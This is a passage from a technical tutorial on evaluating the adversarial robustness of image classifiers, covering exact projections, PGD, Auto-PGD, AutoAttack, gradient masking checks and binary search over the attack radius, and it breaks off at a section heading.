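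In the example, the breakpoints in $\eta^2$ are $0.01/0.36 \approx 0.028$ and $0.25/0.09 \approx 2.778$. The squared norm of the clipped vector rises with slope 0.45 up to the first breakpoint, where it is 0.0125, and with slope 0.09 from there to the second, where it is 0.26. The target, $0.3^2 = 0.09$, is between these two values, so $\eta^2$ is between the two breakpoints. Subtracting $(0.26 - 0.09)/0.09 \approx 1.889$ from the second breakpoint gives $\eta^2 \approx 0.889$ and $\eta \approx 0.943$. Multiplying $v$ by 0.943 and clipping gives the exact projection, $(0.1, 0.283)$.

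The answers agree because both methods return $\mathrm{clip}(\eta v)$ with norm $\varepsilon$, where $\eta = 1/(1+\lambda)$. Rauber and Bethge present their algorithm as rescaling rather than projection, and the two are the same only when $v$ has to shrink. Since $\lambda$ cannot be negative, a projection never uses a scale above 1. With a radius of 0.4 in the same example, the clipped vector $(0.1, 0.3)$ already fits in the ball, so it is the projection. Clipping-aware rescaling would use a scale of about 1.29 and return $(0.1, 0.387)$, which has norm 0.4 and is further from $v$.

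To use the algorithm as a projection, code should therefore first clip $v$ and check whether the result has norm at most $\varepsilon$. This check also handles the case where no scale can reach the radius because the pixels that $v$ changes are all at their limits and the norm is still below $\varepsilon$.

Scaling up is useful for attacks that add random noise, which should use the entire radius. Rauber and Bethge report that the noise attacks in Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, now calculate the scale directly instead of finding it by binary search. The direct calculation is also differentiable, so a training procedure can pass gradients through the rescaling, for example to learn which noise does the most damage. A gradient attack doesn't have to fill the ball, and a longer perturbation does not necessarily have a higher loss.

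Rauber and Bethge consider the iterative search slow. The difference in speed between bisection and sorting should matter less within PGD, since neither queries the model, and a gradient through a large network usually takes far more computation than a few dozen passes over the input.

### Effect on an attack, and the order in current code

A poor projection can do more than waste part of one step. Suppose that the loss is $2\delta_1 + \delta_2$, so that its gradient always points in the direction of $v$, and that PGD takes steps of length 0.1 from $x = (0.9, 0.5)$ with a radius of 0.3. If it runs until it stops moving, it ends at a different point with each projection:

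| Projection | Final perturbation | l2 norm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, then box | (0.1, 0.253) | 0.272 | 0.453 |
| Box, then ball | (0.087, 0.287) | 0.3 | 0.460 |
| Exact | (0.1, 0.283) | 0.3 | 0.483 |

Only the exact projection reaches the largest available loss. If the label changed at a loss of 0.47, an attack using either sequential projection would fail no matter how many steps it took, because it would reach a point where the projection exactly undoes each further step. Shorter steps bring both attacks closer to the maximum loss. Rescaling first also leaves the perturbation's norm below the radius, which is one reason for a search to record the norms of the perturbations it finds.

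The order therefore matters when comparing packages, and the available descriptions conflict for APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Liang and colleagues state that the l2 version in AutoAttack, a widely used ensemble of attacks, clips to the box first. The APGD code in Torchattacks, whose documentation links to AutoAttack's repository, rescales to the ball first and then clips to $[0, 1]$. It does this after the gradient step and again after mixing in part of the previous movement. It also clips after adding a random starting perturbation of norm $\varepsilon$, so the attack can begin well inside the ball.

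Either the Torchattacks version departs from AutoAttack or Liang and colleagues describe the order wrongly. Anyone whose results depend on the order can test the installed version with the two-pixel example. If the projection step turns $v = (0.6, 0.3)$ into a perturbation of norm 0.167, the code rescales first. Rescaling first may do only limited harm in an attack like APGD, because the Torchattacks code halves the step size when progress stalls, and shorter steps reduce the shortfall.

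### Evidence from l1 attacks

The clearest measurements of the effect of an inexact projection concern the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Projecting onto an l1 ball subtracts the same amount from the magnitude of every coordinate, stopping at 0. With an l1 radius of 0.3, the example vector $(0.6, 0.3)$ loses 0.3 from each coordinate and becomes $(0.3, 0)$, which clipping reduces to $(0.1, 0)$. Projecting and then clipping therefore uses a third of the radius and leaves the second pixel unchanged. The exact projection onto the ball and the box is $(0.1, 0.2)$.

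Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, found that two existing l1 versions of PGD project onto the ball and then onto the box. They prove that the exact projection onto the intersection never has a smaller l1 norm than this two-step approximation. The exact projection's norm is strictly larger whenever it equals the radius and the ball projection falls outside the box. They say the approximation "hides" part of the allowed set from the attack. The exact projection takes on the order of $n \log n$ operations for $n$ coordinates, the same order as projecting onto the l1 ball alone.

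They first simulated single steps with random inputs and directions. When a step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the ball while the approximation landed far inside it. SLIDE, one of the two existing attacks, changes 31 of the 3,072 coordinates per step on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, so the approximation affects it strongly.

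Croce and Hein then ran older attacks and two variants of their own l1-APGD with each projection, using 100 iterations on 1,000 test images and two CIFAR-10 models. The exact projection gave a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in almost every case. The older attacks improved slightly and l1-APGD improved considerably, with the clearest gains on a model trained against l2 perturbations. At an l1 radius of 12, that model's robust accuracy was 32.3% under the original SLIDE and 27.1% under l1-APGD. The projection accounts for only part of this 5.2-point difference, because l1-APGD also adapts its step size and the number of pixels it changes, and starts with larger radii.

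Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients, had a similar problem. It usually creates a perturbation on the surface of the ball and then clips it, but this performed poorly for l1. Croce and Hein instead tripled each proposed change before projecting exactly, which made the attack more effective.

These results probably overstate the problem for l2. Croce and Hein expect the box to matter most for l1, where they use a radius of 12, and they give 0.5 as the standard l2 radius. L1 attacks also concentrate their changes on a few pixels, which soon reach 0 or 1. An l2 perturbation of norm 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates changes each by 0.009, so clipping would affect only values already within 0.009 of 0 or 1.

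*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) reports a much larger gap under stricter constraints. Its attack also limits the change to any single coordinate and enforces this limit, together with the l1 ball and the box, by exact projection after every step, again using bisection. This preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping a finished perturbation to the same limit. Clipping at the end leaves no later step in which to move the lost change to other pixels, whereas PGD with a sequential projection can still adjust at the next step. The 88 points are therefore a poor guide to how much projecting in the wrong order reduces attack success.

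## Projected gradient descent at one radius, and why it misses adversarial examples

PGD searches for a misclassification within a fixed radius by alternating between a step that increases the loss and a projection that returns the perturbation to the allowed set. It is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. The attacker supplies an input $x$ with label $y$, a radius $\varepsilon$, a step size $\alpha$, a number of steps $N$ and a number of runs $R$.

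1. Start: set $\delta$ to zero, or draw it at random from the allowed set.
2. Gradient: compute the logits at $x + \delta$ and the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Step: move to $v = \delta + \alpha d$, where $d$ is $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ for l-infinity and $g/\|g\|_2$ for l2.
4. Projection: replace $v$ with the nearest perturbation inside the ball and the pixel box. This is the new $\delta$.
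5. Success test: if the model gives $x + \delta$ a wrong label, stop and return $\delta$. Otherwise go back to the gradient, until the run has taken $N$ steps.
6. Restart: begin again from a new random start, up to $R$ runs in all. If none succeeds, report a failure.

Each step takes two queries, one forward pass for the logits and one backward pass for the gradient. The success test adds almost no computation, because the next step computes the logits at the new point anyway. Twenty runs of 100 steps therefore take about 4,000 queries per input.

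PGD can prove that an adversarial example exists within the radius by finding one, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists, because PGD checks only the points along its own path. It can miss an adversarial example for several different reasons.

### The direction of a step

For a small step of length $\alpha$ in a direction $d$, the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(x + \delta + \alpha d,\, y) \approx L(x + \delta,\, y) + \alpha\, g^\top d.$$

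The best direction maximizes $g^\top d$ among all $d$ of norm at most 1. This is the same problem as for the linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the solution is $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ under the l-infinity norm and $g/\|g\|_2$ under the l2 norm. A step of size $\alpha$ in that direction raises the loss by about $\alpha$ times the dual norm of $g$. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines the PGD step this way for any norm.

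With $g = (0.006, -0.0001)$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the l-infinity step is $(0.01, -0.01)$ and the l2 step is about $(0.01, -0.0002)$. Neither step depends on the length of $g$, so multiplying the loss by 1,000 would leave the attack's path unchanged. An attack that added $\alpha g$ instead would need a new step size for every model.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single sign step, came first. In 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio repeated the step with a smaller size, clipping after each one. In Kim's formulas, this basic iterative method differs from l-infinity PGD mainly in starting at $x$ instead of at a random point nearby. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attack as one half of a min-max problem, in which training minimizes the loss that the attack maximizes.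 Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM but 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, both at a radius of 8/255, so the single step missed adversarial examples that PGD found.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

A fixed step size limits how precisely the attack can settle. Take a single coordinate with a radius of 0.03, and suppose that the loss peaks at $\delta = 0.025$ and the label is wrong only between 0.021 and 0.029. Starting from zero, sign steps of different sizes lead to different outcomes:

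| Step size | Successive values of $\delta$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.03, 0.01, … | never succeeds |
| 0.012 | 0.012, 0.024, 0.03, 0.018, 0.03, … | succeeds at step 2 only |
| 0.005 | 0.005, 0.01, 0.015, 0.02, 0.025 | succeeds at step 5 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0002, 0.0004, … | still at 0.02 after 100 steps |

More steps would help in the last row but not in the first. With a step of 0.012, the attack passes through an adversarial example but does not end on one, so code that checks only the final iterate would report a failure. The attack should therefore test every iterate.

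Rounding to 8-bit values can also make a successful attack fail. In *Constrained Gradient Descent*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) checked for this at every iteration by rounding a copy of the attacked input, clipping it to the ball and the box, and classifying it. If the copy was not adversarial, the attack continued from the unrounded input.

A useful minimum for the number of steps is enough to cover the distance a coordinate may have to travel. In the l-infinity ball, this can be $2\varepsilon$, from one side to the other, if the attack starts at a random point. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against 7 steps of 2/255, which cover 14/255 of a possible 16/255. Attacking the network with 20 steps instead of 7 lowered its robust accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. Some usage examples in software are much weaker, such as Kim's for l-infinity PGD, which takes two steps of 4/255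 with no random start. It shows how to call the function but would make a poor evaluation.

Restarts help when the outcome depends on where a run begins. If each run independently had a 5% chance of success on some input, one run would miss it 95% of the time and 20 runs would miss it about 36% of the time. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues varied steps and restarts separately at a radius of 0.3:

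| Steps per run | Runs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The strongest attack used 50 times as many gradients as the weakest and removed 3.9 points.

Runs end in different places because they reach different local maxima of the loss. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The maxima it reached were about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima, but acknowledged that isolated higher ones might exist.

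The conjecture has held fairly well for their own networks, since much stronger attacks later lowered the accuracy by only a point or two. It is less useful for an input whose label changes within the narrow range of losses that the runs reach, because one run can succeed and the next fail. It also concerns the cross-entropy, and a high cross-entropy does not always mean a wrong label.

### Auto-PGD

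A good attack needs large steps to explore the ball and small steps to settle near a maximum. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built Auto-PGD (APGD) to move from large steps to small ones without a step size chosen by hand. APGD starts with a step size $\eta$ of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the l-infinity ball, and may halve it at fixed checkpoints.

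In a run of 100 steps the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size did not change at the previous checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles. An attack that repeatedly makes three small gains and then one large drop increases the loss in 75% of its steps but makes no overall progress. After each halving, APGD returns to the perturbation with the highest loss so far. If it halves the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints, the last steps are $\varepsilon/64$ long.

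Each update also includes momentum, a share of the previous movement. With $P$ for the projection and $d_k$ for the step direction, APGD computes

$$u = P(\delta_k + \eta\, d_k), \qquad \delta_{k+1} = P\big(\delta_k + 0.75\,(u - \delta_k) + 0.25\,(\delta_k - \delta_{k-1})\big).$$

Early steps are so large that successive gradients can point in very different directions, and momentum keeps the path from reversing completely.

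Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at each of three step sizes, on 43 networks trained against l-infinity perturbations. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD found more adversarial examples than the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the other 11 used defences that mask gradients, and on those a constant step of $2\varepsilon$ worked best. The gradient of such a network carries little information, and an attack that keeps jumping across the ball behaves rather like a random search.

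### The loss, and a target for each run

The cross-entropy has a weakness that no step-size rule can repair. Writing $p_i$ for the probability of class $i$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i.$$

When the model is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and every term shrinks. The attack uses only the gradient's direction, so a small gradient is harmless unless rounding changes it. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the total probability of the other classes falls below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, and the first term becomes zero. With two classes, this happens at a logit gap of about 17. At larger gaps the remaining terms also round to zero, and the attack does not move coordinates whose gradient is zero.

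Scaling up the logits alone can cause this without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Matan Atzmon and colleagues, using 100 steps of PGD. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient and gave a far more accurate estimate of robustness.

The margin avoids this problem because its gradient, $\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y$ for the strongest rival $i$, does not fade with confidence. It still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could disrupt it too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit:

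$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

For the cat picture with logits 2.1, 1.8 and −0.5, this gives −0.3/2.6, or about −0.12. If all three logits were 1,000 times larger, the margin would be −300, but the DLR would still be about −0.12.

The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size in their experiments. This table gives the average robust accuracy over the 43 networks, where lower means a stronger attack:

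| | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-step PGD | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered the measured robust accuracy by about 4 to 5 points, and replacing the step rule lowered it by 1 or 2. The margin and DLR losses performed similarly on average, but the margin loss did 21 points worse than DLR on one network and was never more than 5 points better. For l2 attacks, the three losses hardly differed.

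Even with a sound loss, an untargeted attack can move towards a class whose boundary isn't the nearest, because the margin's gradient involves only one incorrect class, the one with the highest current logit. Running the attack once for each incorrect class avoids this. Croce and Hein targeted the nine incorrect classes with the highest logits at the original image, which on CIFAR-10 are all of them. These targeted runs beat an untargeted attack with five restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in one case by more than 12 points. On MNIST the untargeted attack usually did better.

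A targeted margin loss can also fail because it compares the target only with the strongest of the other classes, and lowering that class's score can make another class the strongest. Lin and colleagues plotted a run in which two such classes alternated as the highest-scoring class and the target never overtook both. On one defence, 226 of 512 CIFAR-10 images had some radius at which the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times. Their remedy is to sum the target's shortfall against every class that still scores higher, so that the attack lowers all of them together. With this loss, Auto-PGD found between 0.5% and 12.3% more targeted adversarial examples on average, depending on the dataset and model.

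Lin and colleagues also questioned the projection, because the gradient is computed without accounting for the clip that follows. The steps can therefore keep pushing towards the outside of the ball when a successful perturbation lies in another direction. Their attack lets the perturbation leave the ball and penalizes the excess with growing weight. It found a further 0.3% to 1.3%, but some of that gain may come from tuning its starting threshold for individual defences.

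### AutoAttack

Because different attacks fail on different models, Croce and Hein combined four of them into *AutoAttack*, with fixed settings:

- APGD on the cross-entropy, untargeted, in a single run;
- APGD on a targeted form of the DLR, with nine target classes;
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a plane, also with nine targets;
- Square Attack, the gradient-free random search, with 5,000 queries.

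The gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. An input counts as robust only if all four fail, which costs roughly 9,700 queries for an input that survives. The results of each attack on four CIFAR-10 networks, at radii of 8/255 or 0.031, show the need for a mixture (all figures are robust accuracy in per cent):

| Defence | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
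|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues' network | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 36.6 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

On the first network, the three gradient attacks give accuracies within one percentage point of each other. On the second, someone using only the cross-entropy loss would have concluded that the attack barely worked, because it left accuracy close to the 81.3% measured on unperturbed images. On the last, FAB did not change any of the network's correct predictions.

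AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original evaluation for all but one of 49 deterministic networks from published papers. The accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. Targeted APGD was the most reliable of AutoAttack's four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best individual attack, while APGD with the cross-entropy loss was once 89 points behind.

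### Whether 100 steps are enough

Liang and colleagues tested AutoAttack's default step limit on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet. They raised the limit to 500 steps for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet-100, then recorded the step at which APGD and FAB reached their best objective value. That step varied widely from image to image and often came after the default limit. They concluded that AutoAttack usually stops too early, and that even the raised limits might not be enough.

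For APGD, the result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the checkpoints are set as fractions of the total number of steps. The first comes at step 110 in a run of 500 steps and at step 220 in a run of 1,000. At step 100, both runs are still taking their initial steps of $2\varepsilon$, whereas a run of 100 steps would have finished its fine search. The longer runs would therefore tend to reach their best value late, even if shorter runs ended nearly as high. Comparing complete runs of different lengths is fairer. Croce and Hein did this on four networks with runs of 25 to 1,000 steps, and the longer runs reached higher losses.

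FAB has no such schedule, so its late improvements are more direct evidence that shorter runs stop too early. But with either attack, the objective can improve without any more images being misclassified. APGD's loss can keep rising after the predicted label has changed, and FAB may only be shrinking a perturbation that already causes misclassification.

Liang and colleagues propose stopping the solver when its solution satisfies the constraints and is nearly *stationary*, rather than after a set number of steps. Stationary means that no small allowed move would improve the solution to first order. This test shows whether the search has finished, but not whether it found the highest maximum.

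### Gradient masking

More steps and restarts help little against *gradient masking*, where a model has adversarial examples nearby but its gradients don't lead an attack to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

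One of the seven was *thermometer encoding*, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes only in jumps, so a tiny change to the pixel usually leaves it the same, and the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The designers built an attack for these discrete inputs and reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 0.031, or 80% with adversarial training.

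Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp in the backward pass only. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but points in a useful direction, and the attack can average out the errors over many steps. The attack lowered the two figures from 50% to 0% and from 80% to 30%. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% in the same comparison. The encoding had therefore made the trained network less robust, because the network had learned to resist an attack that seldom found the worst perturbations.

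Randomness also masks gradients. One ImageNet defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw can be wrong for the next. The defence kept 32.8% accuracy against the strongest attack in its original paper. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws and reduced accuracy to 0%.

Randomness in a model also makes it harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues found a defence that misclassified unperturbed test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the label came out wrong. Athalye and colleagues guarded against lucky draws by counting an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the same attacked image ten times out of ten.

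Saturation, where a component's output hardly changes with its input, can also mask gradients. The most common case is the softmax of a very confident network. Very deep computations can have a similar effect, because backpropagation multiplies many factors together and the product can vanish or explode. Numerical problems can mask gradients too. One defence passed its output through $\log(\exp(\cdot))$, which is mathematically the identity but made the gradients unstable, and removing this step let attacks succeed.

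Masking can also be deliberate. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can alter which values are kept and make the logits jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin along a random direction and saw flat stretches separated by sudden drops and rises, so the gradient at a point describes only the stretch containing that point.

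The original paper claimed 13.1% robust accuracy for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the input at each of 100 steps, or about two million gradients per image. Their attack reduced these accuracies to 0% and 0.16%.

They broke thirteen defences, including this one, and nearly all of them had already faced attacks designed for them. They concluded that nobody can automate the design of such attacks. AutoAttack's result for k-Winners-Take-All supports this conclusion, since it left 18.5% accuracy on a network that used the same defence but was probably not identical to theirs.

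### Checks for a failed attack

Some results are impossible, or nearly so, if an attack works properly. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single gradient step finds more adversarial examples than many steps do.
- An attack without access to gradients beats one that has them.
- Success does not approach 100% at very large radii.
- Random sampling inside the ball finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
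- A much larger radius does not bring a much higher success rate.

The check at large radii works because every valid image is within reach at an l-infinity radius of 1, so an attack should defeat any classifier that uses more than one label. A radius of 0.5 is nearly enough, since an attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey, which a deterministic classifier must give a single label. With ten equally common classes, that label is wrong for at least 90% of the images, so each of those has an adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7 after testing only with FGSM.

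Success must also never fall as the radius grows. If PGD succeeds at one radius and fails at a larger one, the second run missed an example that exists. (Such a miss can send a binary search in the wrong direction.)

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends comparing gradient-based and gradient-free attacks on individual inputs as well as on average. The gradient-free attack should succeed on very few inputs where the gradient-based one fails. k-Winners-Take-All fails this check even on average, since the gradient-free Square Attack left 20.4% accuracy and the gradient-based targeted APGD left 32.3%. Thermometer encoding had already failed the check in its designers' own evaluation, where adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left 80%.

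The failure of a transfer or gradient-free attack is less informative than its success. Examples made on another network often don't transfer, and Tramèr and colleagues put the success rate of even the best such attacks below one half. Randomised models can defeat gradient-free attacks too.

Programming errors can also make PGD miss adversarial examples. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, found critical errors in attack libraries that stop some attacks from running properly. Running the same code on an undefended network would expose the worst of these errors, because PGD should succeed there on almost every image at common radii.

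A model can pass all of these checks and still be much less robust than it appears. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) applied them to defences where one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and steers the attack badly. On the feature-scattering network, FGSM succeeded on 22.6% of images, PGD on 31.4%, a gradient-free attack on 28.2%, and random sampling on none. PGD with no effective limit on the perturbation size succeeded on all of them, so the network passed every check. Yet AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy from a reported 60.6% to 36.6%. A different gradient-free attack might have exposed the problem, because Square Attack beat APGD with the cross-entropy loss by 5 points.

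Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observe in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have nevertheless come to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. They argue that the test is not sufficient because the signs do not cover every case of masking. A warning sign is good evidence that an attack has failed, but the absence of all five does not make a failure at radius $\varepsilon$ evidence that $r^*$ is larger than $\varepsilon$.

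## Binary search on the radius

To estimate the smallest perturbation that works, an evaluator can run PGD at several radii, and binary search is an economical way to choose them. The search keeps a *bracket*, an interval whose lower end is a radius where PGD failed and whose upper end is a radius where it succeeded. It runs PGD at the midpoint and moves one end of the bracket there. (Some minimum-norm attacks run a binary search over a penalty weight instead, which is a different procedure.)

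### The procedure for one input and for a batch

In the pseudocode below, `PGD` stands for the whole fixed-budget attack, including any restarts, and returns either a perturbation or nothing.

```
function SEARCH(x, y, start, max_radius, tol):
    if the model gives x a label other than y: return 0

    low = 0
    high = start
    delta = PGD(x, y, radius = high)
    while delta is nothing:              # find a radius that succeeds
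        if high == max_radius: return "no example found"
        low = high
        high = min(2 * high, max_radius)
        delta = PGD(x, y, radius = high)
    best = delta

    while high - low > tol:              # halve the bracket
        mid = (low + high) / 2
        delta = PGD(x, y, radius = mid)
        if delta is nothing:
            low = mid
        else:
            high = mid
            best = delta

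    return low, high, best
```

Zero is a safe lower bound because the model classifies the unperturbed input correctly. The largest radius worth trying is 1 for the l-infinity norm and the distance from $x$ to the farthest corner of the pixel box for l2. An attack that fails at that radius is usually broken.

Each run in the second loop halves the bracket. If the bracket starts with width $W$, then $n$ runs reduce it to $W/2^n$, and reaching a tolerance $\tau$ takes

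$$n = \lceil \log_2 (W/\tau) \rceil$$

runs. Starting from $[0, 0.5]$, a tolerance of 0.01 takes 6 runs and a tolerance of 0.00001 takes 16.

A batch needs a separate bracket for each input. Once PGD has succeeded at every upper end, the halving loop becomes:

```
repeat n times:
    mid = (low + high) / 2               # one radius per input
    delta, success = PGD(X, Y, radius = mid)
    for each input b:
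        if success[b]:
            high[b] = mid[b]
            best[b] = delta[b]
        else:
            low[b] = mid[b]
```

Suppose two inputs have robustness radii of 0.1 and 0.3, and the search for each starts with the interval $[0, 0.5]$. The first run tests both inputs at 0.25. The attack succeeds on the first input and fails on the second, so the next run tests them at 0.125 and 0.375. The projection and the step size must therefore use a different radius for each input, and an attack function that accepts only one radius per call has to be changed.

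With a single bracket for the whole batch, the search would instead find the smallest radius at which a chosen share of the inputs fail. This suits *universal* perturbations, where one perturbation has to work on many inputs. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes such a search over l-infinity radii from 0 to 255, in units of one 8-bit step. A run counts as a success if its perturbation reaches a set misclassification rate.

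### Existence is monotone in the radius, but PGD's success is not

Binary search relies on a yes-or-no condition that changes only once as the radius grows. The existence of an adversarial example within the ball is such a condition, because any example in one ball is also in every larger ball.

The search, however, tests whether PGD finds an adversarial example, not whether one exists, and PGD can succeed at one radius and fail at a larger one. In the earlier one-coordinate example, PGD with steps of 0.02 never succeeded at a radius of 0.03 because it kept jumping over the misclassified interval around 0.025. At a radius of 0.025, the projection stops the second step at 0.025, inside that interval, so PGD succeeds.

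PGD found an adversarial example at the upper end of the final bracket, so $r^*$ is at most that radius. The lower end is only the largest radius at which PGD failed, and $r^*$ can lie below it. The upper end is a better estimate than the midpoint, because PGD has not found an example at the midpoint radius.

### A search without errors

The linear classifier $f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2 + 1.2$ at $x = (0.5, 0.5)$ has an l-infinity robustness radius of exactly 0.1. Suppose that PGD has succeeded at 0.5 and makes no mistakes afterwards:

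| Run | Radius | PGD | Bracket after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | succeeds | [0, 0.25] |
| 2 | 0.125 | succeeds | [0, 0.125] |
| 3 | 0.0625 | fails | [0.0625, 0.125] |
| 4 | 0.09375 | fails | [0.09375, 0.125] |
| 5 | 0.109375 | succeeds | [0.09375, 0.109375] |
| 6 | 0.1015625 | succeeds | [0.09375, 0.1015625] |

The final bracket contains 0.1 and is 0.5/64 = 0.0078125 wide. Its upper end is 1.6% too high. More runs would bring the upper end as close to 0.1 as the evaluator likes.

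### A search with one miss

Now suppose the second run fails even though an adversarial example exists at that radius. PGD is unlikely to miss it on a linear classifier, so this worked example stands in for a network where PGD might.

| Run | Radius | PGD | Bracket after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | succeeds | [0, 0.25] |
| 2 | 0.125 | fails wrongly | [0.125, 0.25] |
| 3 | 0.1875 | succeeds | [0.125, 0.1875] |
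| 4 | 0.15625 | succeeds | [0.125, 0.15625] |
| 5 | 0.140625 | succeeds | [0.125, 0.140625] |
| 6 | 0.1328125 | succeeds | [0.125, 0.1328125] |

The search never returns to radii below 0.125. Every later run succeeds, and each success moves the upper end closer to 0.125, which is 25% above the true value. After 16 runs the bracket is less than 0.00001 wide but excludes the true value. Its width depends on the number of runs and doesn't measure how often PGD missed an adversarial example.

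Early misses can raise the estimate the most. If the bracket contains $r^*$ before run $k$ and an example exists at the midpoint, the midpoint is at most $W/2^k$ above $r^*$. A miss in that run, followed only by successes, therefore raises the final estimate by less than $W/2^k$. In this example, that limit is 0.25 for the first run and about 0.008 for the sixth. A miss in the first run would have led the search to 0.25, two and a half times the true value.

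On a deterministic model, PGD can't produce a false success, so its only errors are missed adversarial examples, which make the model look more robust than it is.

Four of the six runs in the correct trace have to succeed. If each independently had a 5% chance of a miss, the final bracket would contain 0.1 with probability $0.95^4$, or about 81%. A finer tolerance lowers this probability because it adds runs that can miss, though misses in later runs cause only small errors.

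The independence assumption is unrealistic, and the true probability could be higher or lower. Without a random start, PGD is deterministic, so repeating a failed run gives the same failure. Random starts vary the path, but every run still attacks the same input on the same network, and a problem such as gradient masking can make them all fail. If the 5% miss rate came entirely from 5% of inputs on which PGD always fails, the search would be right for the other 95% and would find no adversarial example for the rest.

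Misses may also be concentrated just above $r^*$, where the misclassified points fill only a small part of the ball. Suppose that the runs at 0.25 and 0.125 always succeed and those at 0.109375 and 0.1015625 each miss 30% of the time. The final bracket then contains $r^* = 0.1$ only 49% of the time. The search would often be wrong, but only slightly, since a miss at 0.109375 leads to an estimate about 9% too high if the later runs succeed.

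An upward scan is less fragile than binary search. With radii spaced 1/128 apart, the scan first succeeds at 0.1015625, and a miss there raises the estimate by only one grid step. But reaching that radius takes 13 runs, and 12 of them fail, which makes them the slow ones. A scan takes little computation when the attack needs only one gradient. The gradient-sign attack in Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* documentation works this way, by default trying up to 1,000 step sizes in increasing order until the label changes.

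### Limiting the damage from a miss

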